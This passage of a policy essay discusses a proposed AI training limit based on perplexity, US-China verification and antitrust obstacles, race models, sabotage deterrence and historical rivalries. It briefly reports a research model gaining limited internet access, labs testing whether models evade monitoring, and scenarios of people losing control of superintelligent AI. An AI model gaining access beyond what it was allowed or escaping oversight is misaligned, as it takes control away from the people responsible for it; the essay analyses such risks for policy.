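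This is a strong objection to using perplexity alone, but Pachocki did not propose that. He had already admitted that it misses gains from reasoning and that labs' scores are hard to compare. Kaplan's examples also come from 2024 and 2025, when prediction improved slowly. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but have improved quickly since GPT-5.3. Perplexity may therefore be more informative about the next models than it was about o3.

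Kaplan would combine several other measures. Labs would test finished models' abilities, check whether models can evade monitoring, track how much AI speeds up research, admit resident outside auditors, and wait before using a new model to build its successor. These probably measure danger better than perplexity does, but they are less suited to diplomacy because each requires a lot of judgement and someone inside the lab.

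### Who would have to accept the limit

OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a limit set at the frontier before most of their rivals, but it would also have to bind Google, Meta and xAI, and in China at least DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.AI. If the Chinese labs are well short of the limit, they could accept it now and give up almost nothing, while it would hold back only the American labs. The agreement would be harder to keep a year or two later, when a Chinese lab was ready to cross the limit.

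Beijing might still be suspicious of the plan, because Amodei's September essay asked for both a slowdown and tighter chip controls on China. Alberto quotes the state-run Global Times, which called it an attempt to curb China's AI development "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

No American law would make the labs comply with such an agreement. In remarks quoted by thezvi, Sam Altman linked the idea to the White House accord of September, whose signatories promised to develop common safety standards. But Mascellino reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said companies should police themselves. A signed agreement with China would not be enough either. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a president cannot by himself turn a treaty into domestic law if the treaty was not written to take effect directly. Congress would have to act,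 but the Senate bill now under discussion concerns the release of models, while Pachocki is worried about models that labs use internally for AI research and might never release.

China has no law that limits training either, but its officials have less need for one. They could add a limit to the technical standard that models must meet before registration. Research models need no registration, but officials could informally pressure a lab that wants a stock market listing or state funding. It is less certain that the labs would comply fully, since DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips after officials had encouraged it to use Huawei's.

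### Competition law

The American labs cannot simply agree with one another to stop building better models. Competitors who agree to limit what they produce usually break antitrust law, and such a pact would be fairly close to that. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to let engineers defend a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competition would endanger the public.

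Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs can discuss safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety.

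Lehane is probably right about talks between the companies. In 2014 the antitrust agencies issued a statement that reassured companies that share technical information about cyber threats, and comparing perplexity scores might qualify for similar treatment. But as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains, that statement does not settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking experts, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), whether an agreement to slow down needs special protection. The labs could ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance, though its approval would not stop private plaintiffs from suing. If Congress imposed the limit itself, most of the antitrust problem would disappear, because the companies would be obeying a law rather than making a deal.

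Chinese labs that joined a private agreement could also face American lawsuits. When American buyers sued Chinese makers of vitamin C for fixing prices, the companies argued that the Chinese government had required them to do so. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that American judges need not accept the Chinese government's interpretation of its own law, but an appeals court dismissed the case in 2021, after 16 years of litigation. A Chinese lab might therefore want a written order from its government before joining. The order would also be useful evidence for Washington.

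### Open weights

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* asks whether developers of open-weight models would accept a perplexity cap. A cap would have to apply before publication and leave a safety margin, because other people can use reinforcement learning to make a published model more capable, and potentially more dangerous, without changing its perplexity much.

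The advantage of open weights for this purpose is that outsiders can test them. Anyone with a copy of a published base model (the version before later training) can measure its perplexity on a text of their choice. American officials could check a published Chinese model without Beijing's permission, but Chinese officials could not do the same for Claude. The check fails if the lab publishes only the fully trained version, whose perplexity may differ from the base model's, or keeps a stronger model for itself.

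### Checking and punishing

Inspectors could check unpublished models only from outside the labs or through whatever access the labs allowed. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* argues that past arms treaties limited things that satellites and sensors could detect, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

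Belfield describes a partial solution in which auditors would send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answered late might be busy with an undeclared training run. Auditors would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was computing, so companies with secrets to protect might accept the method. But it works best against enormous training runs, which frontier models may no longer need. Belfield expected governments to start taking an interest at 10²⁶ operations, and Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that to train, many of them much less.

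Inspectors could instead bring their own test text into a lab, run the model on it and leave with a single number. That would reveal very little about how the lab built the model, but the lab could give them last year's model to test. Independent evaluators working inside the company would be harder to fool, and Amodei and Altman have both said they will allow this. It is hard to imagine Beijing letting an American evaluator into DeepSeek, or Washington letting a Chinese one into OpenAI. Each country might rely on its own inspectors and exchange reports with the other, but the reports would be only as credible as the governments that issued them.

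The value of checking also depends on why a government might cheat. The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model of a two-country race from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks. In one case, both countries would rather pause but each fears that the other will continue, and good verification could solve most of that problem. In another, the leader pauses and the country behind races to overtake it. There, it helps if the country behind takes the danger of catastrophe more seriously, but cutting its chip supply does not help. By this reasoning, sharing evidence about runaway agents with Beijing may do more for an agreement than export controls.

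In 2024, Belfield proposed denying advanced chips to countries that do not submit to inspection by an international agency. This threat has since lost much of its force against China, because Washington already withholds the best chips and, according to Bessent, Chinese companies have ordered few of the second-tier H200s that they can buy with a licence. Offering to relax the controls if China complied might be more persuasive, but Congress would have to tolerate it. Either country could also retaliate through trade, as China did with rare earths in October 2025. That would punish the state but might barely affect the lab that broke the rule.

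### Whether a state-steered system makes firmer promises

Beijing can order a lab to stop, while Washington mostly has to ask. The American labs' record on their own promises gives some reason to doubt a US commitment, but it doesn't show that China's would be more reliable.

In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. It dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one careful lab would not help if its rivals kept going. Axios reported that OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's leaders say this came "at a real competitive cost", and complain that they did not know whether other labs were following comparable standards.

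Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced new voluntary steps, including the six-week delay to Anthropic's next training run. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research to make later models more capable, though safety work is exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either promise, and that Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. But Anthropic's share prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there could bring lawsuits, so the article's author believes that a delay took place.

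These promises lasted only as long as the companies wanted them to, which is a serious weakness. But the reversals were public. Anthropic had to rewrite a published policy, and critics noticed at once. Some employees of American companies also resign and explain why, as the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon did in September, and the companies can sue the government. A Chinese diplomat who wanted to know whether an American lab had broken its word could consult newspapers, investors' documents and court filings.

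An American diplomat would have fewer ways to find out whether China was keeping an agreement than a Chinese diplomat would have in the United States. If Beijing ordered its labs to observe a limit and later told one of them to ignore it, the lab could not safely sue or complain, and its investors might not learn of the change. Beijing is better able than Washington to keep a promise, but it can also more easily break one in secret. In Putnam's terms, the American risk is mostly involuntary defection, where a government cannot deliver what it promised, and the Chinese risk is mostly voluntary defection, where it chooses not to.

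The closest precedent had mixed results. In September 2015, Presidents Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking. The security company FireEye reported a sharp fall in intrusions by Chinese groups, but found that it had begun in 2014, before the agreement. China may have kept its promise for a while, but by November 2018 a senior NSA official was saying publicly that it had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed.

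American promises also break for reasons unrelated to companies. The Trump administration dropped its predecessor's controls on model weights after four months. In Shenzhen, Trump assured Xi that there would be no problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". Trump's term ends in January 2029, so Chinese officials planning for the 2030s would want that assurance written into American law.

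Chinese secrecy has limits too. Liang Wenfeng's reported remarks to DeepSeek's investors leaked, and Chinese labs publish detailed technical papers. Most importantly, they publish model weights, which foreign researchers can test. Beijing would therefore struggle to hide a breach if the lab released the model, but could hide one fairly easily if the lab kept the model for itself or the army.

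## How a government takeover on one side could change the race

A government that ran its country's only frontier lab could order the lab to stop, which would remove one obstacle to an agreement between Washington and Beijing. But the rival government might fear that the new project was a weapons programme and hurry to catch up. A takeover could also change how far ahead the leading side is, which may matter as much as the rival's fear.

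### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

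A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If one team succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by D, the leader has to cut its precautions just far enough that the second team no longer gains by trying to overtake it. When D is smaller than e, the leader's safety level is then D/e, so the risk of disaster is 1 − D/e.

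With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, which would give it a 30% chance of a success worth 1, or an expected payoff of 0.3. If it stays behind, it has a 50% chance of a rival's success worth 0.6 to it, which is also an expected payoff of 0.3. It gains nothing by racing, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If the leader had chosen a safety level of 0.6, the second team could have won with a safety level of 0.4, for an expected payoff of 0.4 instead of the 0.36 from staying behind.

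Now suppose a government takes over the leading lab and enmity doubles to 0.8. This is plausible if losing to a state might mean losing the next war, instead of just losing customers as it would with a company. Staying behind a leader with a safety level of 0.5 is then worth only 0.1 to the second team, so it would race. The leader has to cut its safety to 0.25 to discourage it, which raises the risk to 75%.

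| Situation | Lead (D) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (D/e) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the takeover | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Enmity doubles | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Enmity doubles and the lead doubles | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Enmity doubles and the lead triples | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Enmity doubles and the lead halves | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 88% |

In this model, a takeover makes the race safer only if it increases the lead by a larger factor than it increases enmity. That is possible. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, put China about six months behind in April 2025, and Berg and Ho estimated that pooling American compute would bring progress forward by about a year, which would roughly triple a six-month lead. The last row is also possible, if researchers leave a nationalised lab and it falls behind.

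A takeover by the trailing side has a different effect because it can narrow the lead. If Beijing merged its labs and halved the American lead from 0.2 to 0.1, the risk would rise from 50% to 75% even if neither side became more afraid of the other.

In this model, the best argument for a takeover is that it reduces the number of teams. Armstrong and colleagues also average the risk over many races in which each team's capability is random, between 0 and a maximum μ. When teams know each other's capabilities and μ is no larger than enmity e, the average risk is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)), where n is the number of teams. With μ and e both at 0.4, the average risk is 86% for six teams (say, five American labs and one Chinese lab) and 67% for two, because the top two teams are usually further apart in capability when there are fewer teams. If the merger also doubles enmity, the risk goes back up to 83%,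 which removes nearly all the benefit.

Secrecy increases the risk at these settings. The model's best-known finding is that risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Two secretive state projects, however, would each know their own capability but not the other's. The average risk for two teams is then 81%, compared with 67% when both teams know both capabilities. At higher values of μ, where skill matters more than cutting corners, secrecy can be safer.

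### What the model leaves out

The model does not include theft, so it cannot show better security as a benefit of a takeover. If spies copied the leader's weights and methods, D would fall to zero, and so would the safety level given by the formula.

A lab that publishes the weights of its best model gives every trailing team a better starting point, and a government that took over the lab would probably end the releases. This matters more for China, because the leading American labs already keep most of their weights private. If a Chinese takeover ended open releases, American officials would have fewer Chinese models to test and would have to guess more about what China's labs can do.

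The model also has only one prize, but real countries can come second and still get most of the economic benefit, which makes e smaller. If e and the lead were both 0.2, the leader could take every precaution and the risk would be zero. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND reports that Chinese experts mostly seem to see the competition this way, and that they think putting AI to use across the economy matters as much as having the best model.

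The case against a takeover depends on how much it would raise enmity (e), which nobody has measured. If Beijing already fears a private American lab as much as it would fear a state laboratory, a takeover would change little. China's minister of state security named models from Anthropic and OpenAI as threats without saying that either lab works for Washington, which suggests that some of the fear already exists. Enmity would probably not double if officials presented the takeover as a safety measure and opened it to inspection, but it might more than double if they put "Manhattan Project" in its name.

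### Why a crash programme might defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the strongest argument for a national crash programme undermines itself. That argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that whichever state first builds superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, will gain a decisive military advantage, large enough to defeat even a nuclear power without suffering retaliation. The second is that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

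If both assumptions are true, the rival knows it is about to lose its nuclear deterrent and has good reason to attack before the project is finished. It might limit the attack to hacking or conventional strikes on data centres, hoping to keep the war small. Better security does not solve the problem. Spying would let the rival keep pace and leave the project with little advantage, but security good enough to prevent spying may leave force as the rival's only way to stop the project.

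The assumptions also make it more likely that people lose control of the AI. The argument depends on a very fast jump in capability, because if progress were slow, other states would catch up before anyone gained a decisive advantage. A fast jump leaves the least time to learn how to control a system assumed to be capable of defeating any army. The remaining danger Katzke and Futerman describe is domestic, since whoever controlled such a system could also overpower the rest of their own country.

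They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma and not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side wants to hold back if the other will, and races only because it expects the other to race. In their example, both sides get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. (Their printed table has the last two figures the wrong way round for the game they describe.)

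With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice if the rival is more than 11% likely to hold back too. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspection could work even if it were far from perfect. But the threshold depends heavily on the prize for racing alone. If that prize were 8, a government would need to be more than 33% confident that its rival would hold back, and if it were 9.5, more than 67%. If it were above 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma.

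A government takeover would be new evidence that the other side intends to race. At the 11% threshold, Beijing would have to be almost certain of this before it raced too. At 67%, moderate suspicion would be enough. The dispute is therefore mostly about the value of winning alone, after allowing for the risk of war or loss of control along the way.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner gains a large advantage and a disaster would hit everyone. In this model, the players race however large the disaster would be. If a disaster would hit China whether an American or a Chinese project caused it, China does not escape it by holding back while the United States goes ahead. This weakens the hope that fear of disaster will be enough to restrain both governments. It does not rule out an agreement that both can verify, because each side's restraint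 would then depend on the other's.

*The Manhattan Trap* has other limits. It argues against people who expect a decisive military advantage, but officials who want a national project only to protect weights or slow risky work need not expect one. Katzke and Futerman also think a superintelligence project would be easy to spot because it would need enormous data centres, though they concede that smaller or more scattered training runs would be harder to detect. Frontier models may no longer need such large data centres.

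Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that either country would start a war over this, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not stop the project, and both countries have nuclear weapons. They think an attack would be more likely if AI were clearly improving itself very quickly, or if the race made a crisis over Taiwan worse. They still oppose racing, mainly because it would take time and money away from safety. Two of them made much of the same case in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which argues that when one country races, the other becomes more likely to race too.

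### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) starts from almost the same fears but reaches a different conclusion. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They expect any great power to sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence alone, perhaps by hacking a training run and at worst by destroying data centres. If both sides know this, neither dares to race for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

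Barnett and Scher think something like this could be the default if governments make no other arrangement, but that it is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and can sabotage it. Precedents include the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. But the United States and China could each respond with a nuclear strike on the other's homeland, which neither Germany nor Iran could do to its attackers.

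The main objections come from Wildeford and Delaney and from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps, so a rival has no obvious point at which to act and might miss the decisive step. Sabotage may fail, because an attacked company can rebuild or move its training elsewhere. It could also escalate, since the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Beijing might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

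In a commentary that Mazarr quotes, the RAND researchers expect each side to watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". Mazarr also argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, which makes the threat of such strikes hard to believe. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that deterrence depends on governments observing each other's progress more reliably than they probably can.

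Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these dangers come from building superintelligence and would exist without their scheme. Nuclear deterrence depends on knowing who attacked and striking back, but sabotage only has to stop the project, no matter who carries it out. They also propose making the use of fully autonomous AI to develop the next generation of AI a red line. They say most projections give such a process months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to act. One critic, David Abecassis, thinks it might take days or weeks. There is little evidence for either estimate, because nobody has seen such a process run to its end.

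The reply is persuasive about where the danger comes from, but less persuasive about whether threats reduce it. A threat to bomb data centres gives each side a reason to hide them, and hidden data centres make mistakes more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja try to deal with this by asking states to agree on inspections and to avoid protecting their projects in ways that look like an escalation.

A government takeover that merged several labs into one project would leave a rival with fewer targets than the hundreds Mazarr describes, making the rival's threat of sabotage more believable. On Hendrycks and Khoja's theory, this vulnerability should make the country that merged its labs more careful, while on Mazarr's it gives the rival a reason to strike early in a crisis, before the project gets too far.

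Supporters of a takeover want it to improve security, but under the sabotage scheme, if a country protected its data centres against attack while refusing inspection, a rival would take this as a sign of hostile intent. Keeping the project open to inspection would fit the scheme better, but the takeover would then lose some of its value as a defence against spies.

Fully autonomous AI research would cross the red line whether it took place at a private company or a national laboratory, and the leading American companies plan to automate much of their research anyway. If governments adopted this line, ownership would matter less in deciding when to act, though it would still affect whom they blamed.

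Mazarr would replace the threat with restraint. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, improve their intelligence about each other, keep up with each other technically, and make their societies harder to damage. He also wants AI infrastructure dispersed, which would be difficult with one giant project. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND study, similarly recommends that the United States prepare to survive the transition rather than try to win the race or slow it down. Both proposals work better if no single step gives one country a sudden advantage. Mazarr expects gradual and uneven progress, and his plan would be much harder to rely on if he is wrong.

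### Evidence from policy and games

A US commission made a Manhattan-style AI programme the first of its 32 recommendations to Congress in November 2024, according to MeriTalk. It proposed long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the top priority rating for their supplies under the defence production system. This would have made the government a much bigger customer of private labs without nationalising them, though readers in Beijing may have paid more attention to the programme's name than to these details.

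Congress did not create the programme. The commission's ten priorities a year later did not publicly include it either, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*, though one of them, on the technology race with China, is in a classified annex. The public proposals included renting advanced chips to Chinese users through the cloud instead of selling them, and a "Quantum First" goal for 2030. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026) reports that the commission's 2026 report found the gap in computing power remained significant, mainly because of American export controls. This weakens the argument for a takeover a little, because the United States has kept its lead in computing power without one.

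The Genesis Mission is the closest Washington has come to starting a national project. In his order of November 2025, Trump compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project and directed the Energy Department to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models on one platform, for work in areas such as fusion, materials and biotechnology. That December the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. Genesis left the private labs in place, so a rival's reaction to it is fair evidence of how that rival responds to the language of a takeover, but poor evidence of how it would respond to an actual one.

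Beijing does not seem to have answered with a crash programme to build superintelligence. The AI Plus plan, which put scientific research first among its fields, came out three months before Genesis, and the party called for "extraordinary measures" in core technologies about a month before it. Xi's push for self-reliance in April 2025 did follow the commission's recommendation, but China had by then been under American chip controls for two and a half years, a more obvious cause.

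In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues found little public evidence that China was racing to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks people linked to the United States have created and promoted almost all of the narrative about such a race. They also point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which is odd for a country in an all-out race. Public statements are weak evidence about secret programmes, however. Rendall and colleagues also worry that the narrative could push China into a race.

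Simulation games offer some evidence about a government takeover, which has not happened. In Intelligence Rising, players lead governments and technology companies through years of AI development, and facilitators decide the results of their choices. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues described 43 games, played over four years, in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Players often made international agreements, but these often came under strain, and racing made the simulated world less stable. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal because stolen research could change who was ahead.

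Katzke and Futerman report that players who fell behind also regularly turned to direct military conflict, and they cite this as evidence for their first danger. The facilitators explain that the side behind would probably feel justified in attacking if no treaty protected its independence after the other side deployed transformative AI.

This is useful evidence about how people reason when they believe the winner takes everything, but the game's rules create much of that belief. Players do not die in the wars they start, and many came to the game because they already worried about AI. The facilitators summarised their experience rather than running an experiment, so the 43 games cannot show how much more often war broke out after a government took over its labs. A better test would give half the groups private labs and the other half a national project, keep the technology the same, and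 count how often the side that was behind attacked.

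## What earlier rivalries show about state and company control

No government has yet taken over a frontier lab, so the closest evidence comes from older industries. Four cases cover most of the range between company and state control. The East India Companies were private firms with armies. The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company was a commercial business majority-owned by the British government. Governments ran the nuclear weapons programmes. Huawei is a private Chinese company that the US government treats as an arm of the Chinese state.

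### The East India Companies

Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company in 1600, and the Dutch founded theirs in 1602. Merchants and investors owned both, and boards at home decided where they traded. *Company-states and the creation of the global international system* (Phillips and Sharman, 2020) describes how such firms could also collect taxes, mint coins, try criminals and make war or peace with rulers outside Europe. It calls them "company-states", distinct from both ordinary businesses and mere agents of their governments.

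Governments kept the right to make peace in Europe, but they struggled to make their trading companies observe it. In 1619, after years of fighting over spices, diplomats forced the English and Dutch East India companies into a partnership, as Alison Games recounts in History Today. The news didn't reach Java until early 1620, and in the meantime the Dutch captured four English ships off Sumatra, according to ibiblio's *The End of the Struggle*, an old history that sides with the English. Both companies then strained the agreement. The English failed to provide the ten warships they had promised, and the Dutch tried to drive them out of the Spice Islands by loading them with costs, according to British History Online.

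The worst incident came in 1623 on Amboyna, a clove-growing island in what is now Indonesia. Dutch company officials arrested a Japanese soldier in their own service for asking about the fort's defences. Clulow describes in *Conspiracies, Fear, and the Dutch Empire in Asia* how they tortured him with water until he confessed to a plot with English merchants. They tortured the other suspects too, and in March a tribunal of company employees had ten English merchants and ten Japanese soldiers executed. The governor did not wait for approval from his superiors in Java or from the Dutch government.

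The news reached London more than fourteen months later, when James I was about to sign a treaty with the Dutch. He signed it anyway because he needed their help against Spain. The two governments quarrelled for years over blame and compensation, and the Dutch paid only after losing a war. In August 1654 commissioners awarded the English company £85,000 and the victims' heirs £3,615.

Company control let a governor on a remote island start a dispute between two governments that wanted to be allies. It may also have made the dispute easier to contain, because Parliament was reluctant to go to war for private merchants. In Asia, company control sometimes reduced friction. English company officials could defer to the Mughal emperor without humiliating the English crown, and their directors told them to take his permits in the company's name rather than the nation's.

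England and the Dutch Republic did fight three wars, in 1652–54, 1665–67 and 1672–74, mostly with national navies. Historians disagree about how far trade caused them:

- Israel, in *Competing Cousins*, attributes the wars mainly to commercial rivalry.
- Steven Pincus rejects this view in a book that London Review of Books' *Conviction on the High Seas* discusses.
- Groenveld (1995), in *The Seventeenth-Century Anglo-Dutch Wars*, thinks the first war was neither simply a trade war nor simply a political one.
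- J. R. Jones blamed the second war on the royal court and not on London's merchants, according to *Anglican Royalism and the origins of the Second Anglo-Dutch War*.
- Rommelse (2010), in *The role of mercantilism in Anglo‐Dutch political relations, 1650–74*, argues that trade rivalry stopped dominating relations after the peace of 1667.

Clulow adds that writers have long divided by nationality over whether there was a plot on Amboyna, with the English denying it and the Dutch affirming it.

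### The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company

In 1914, as the Royal Navy was switching from coal to oil, the British government bought a majority of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, which produced oil in Iran. *Petroleum Politics and Persuasion* (Henry, 2021) gives the stake as 51%, and Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Anglo-Persian Oil Company* gives it as 53%. The government also appointed two directors with a veto over everything the company did, but promised to use the veto only on general policy, according to *Oil for British Navy*, a 1914 press report in Papers Past. Managers kept the right to run the business, and the navy got cheap oil under a thirty-year contract.

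From 1912 to 1951 the company paid Iran £118 million, while the British government received nearly twice as much, £49 million in dividends and £175 million in tax. Iran cancelled the concession in 1932, and Britain took the dispute to the League of Nations. The two sides agreed on a new concession the next year.

The second, much worse dispute began in March 1951, when Iran's parliament voted to nationalise the oil industry. The new prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, then took it over. Britain sent warships to the area and considered landing troops, but dropped the idea when President Truman opposed it. The company organised a boycott of Iranian oil. Iran broke off diplomatic relations in October 1952, and in August 1953 the CIA and British intelligence helped to overthrow Mosaddegh. A new contract then gave Iran half the profits.

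Britain and Iran each described the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company in whatever way suited them. Iranian nationalists saw it as an instrument of British power, but at the UN Security Council Mosaddegh argued that Iran had a domestic dispute with a private firm. The British government, which owned most of the firm, wanted the International Court of Justice to treat the concession as an agreement between states. The court refused by nine votes to five in its July 1952 judgment, *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co. Case (Preliminary Objection)*. A government can therefore own most of a company, and in practice be a party to its disputes, without the company's contracts legally becoming the state's.

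Historians still disagree about what caused the 1953 coup in Iran. Ervand Abrahamian puts control of oil first, Mark Gasiorowski stresses American fear of communism, and Darioush Bayandor gives more weight to Mosaddegh's Iranian opponents.

State ownership of the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company gave Britain a direct financial reason to fight Iran over it, but cannot explain why the 1932 dispute ended in a contract and the 1951 dispute in a coup, since the ownership was the same both times. The United States helped in the coup without owning any of the company. In 1954 the CIA organised a coup in Guatemala, whose government had taken land from the United Fruit Company, a private American business.

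### Nuclear weapons

The United States began the Manhattan Project in 1942, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Both governments owned the weapons, directed the research and controlled their use. American companies ran many of the plants, but only as contractors.

State control did not keep the Cold War rivalry calm. In October 1962 the United States blockaded Cuba to force out Soviet missiles. On 27 October Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission, killing the pilot. Like the governor of Amboyna, they acted before their superiors could stop them. But Kennedy and Khrushchev could each order their own side to back down, and they settled the crisis the next day.

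The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, made arms control agreements that mostly held for years. The two countries stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere in 1963 and limited their missiles in 1972. Under a 1987 treaty they destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let inspectors watch. New START, the last treaty to limit the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

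Two other treaties suggest that inspection mattered more to this than state control, although state control meant that neither government had private owners to persuade. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons, which provided for no routine inspections, and then secretly expanded its programme. Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation, ran much of it. By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, binds private companies, and international inspectors visit commercial chemical plants. The American chemical industry supported the treaty.

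Scholars disagree about how much nuclear weapons helped prevent war between the superpowers. John Lewis Gaddis thought they were part of the reason there was no such war, while John Mueller argued that the memory of the Second World War would have been enough to prevent one.

### Huawei

Ren Zhengfei, a former army engineer, founded the telecoms company Huawei in 1987. He owns about 1% of its parent company and can veto major decisions. A trade union committee holds the rest on behalf of employees. In *Who Owns Huawei?* (2019), Christopher Balding and Donald Clarke argued that the employees have only a contractual right to a share of the profits. They thought Huawei might in effect belong to the state if the committee works like other Chinese trade unions, which answer to the Communist Party. Huawei replied that the committee is just a legal vehicle and takes no part in running the business.

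The evidence of spying is also disputed. In 2012 a committee of the US Congress urged American companies to avoid Huawei, but published no proof that the company had spied. The National Security Agency had already broken into Huawei's servers, partly to look for links with the Chinese military, according to documents that Edward Snowden leaked. In 2018 press reports alleged that data from the African Union's headquarters, where Huawei had supplied much of the equipment, had been going to China for five years. Linda Colley's review of Phillips and Sharman's *Outsourcing Empire* in the *London Review of Books* leaves open whether the reports were true.

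From 2010, Britain tried inspecting Huawei's code through a centre that Huawei paid for and British intelligence helped to oversee. In 2019 the centre's overseers reported serious defects, but British experts did not blame the Chinese state for them. Britain still banned Huawei from its 5G networks in 2020, mainly because American sanctions would force Huawei to use chips that were harder to vet.

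In 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from buying Huawei's equipment. That December, Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief, the founder's daughter, at Washington's request. China detained two Canadians days later and freed them in 2021, as soon as she was allowed to leave. The Commerce Department restricted American sales to Huawei in May 2019, and in 2020 extended the restrictions to foreign-made chips that relied on American technology. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021. It also sold its Honor phone business to a group that included companies owned by the Shenzhen government, so restrictions meant to counter state influence moved part of a private company closer to the state.

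ZTE, another Chinese telecoms company, had large state shareholders, which should have made it more suspect than Huawei. In 2018 Washington nearly destroyed ZTE for breaking sanctions, then let it recover after it paid a $1 billion fine and replaced its board. Huawei got no such settlement, probably because it was larger, designed its own advanced chips and led the world in 5G equipment.

### Capability and distrust

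| Case | Who held which rights | Highest step of friction | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| East India Companies, 1600–1674 | Investors owned them, boards directed trade, and local officials decided on force; governments granted the charters | Force: company fighting and three naval wars | Whether there was a plot on Amboyna, and whether trade caused the wars |
| Anglo-Iranian Oil, 1914–1953 | Britain owned a majority and had a veto; managers ran the business | Military threat in 1951, followed by covert action | Whether oil, communism or Iranian politics mattered most in the coup |
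| Nuclear weapons, from 1942 | Governments held nearly all the rights; contractors ran plants | Military threat, and force when Soviet officers shot down the plane | Whether the weapons prevented war |
| Huawei, from 1987 | Ren and his managers run it; a union committee holds most of the shares | Covert action, by the United States | Who owns it, and whether it spied |

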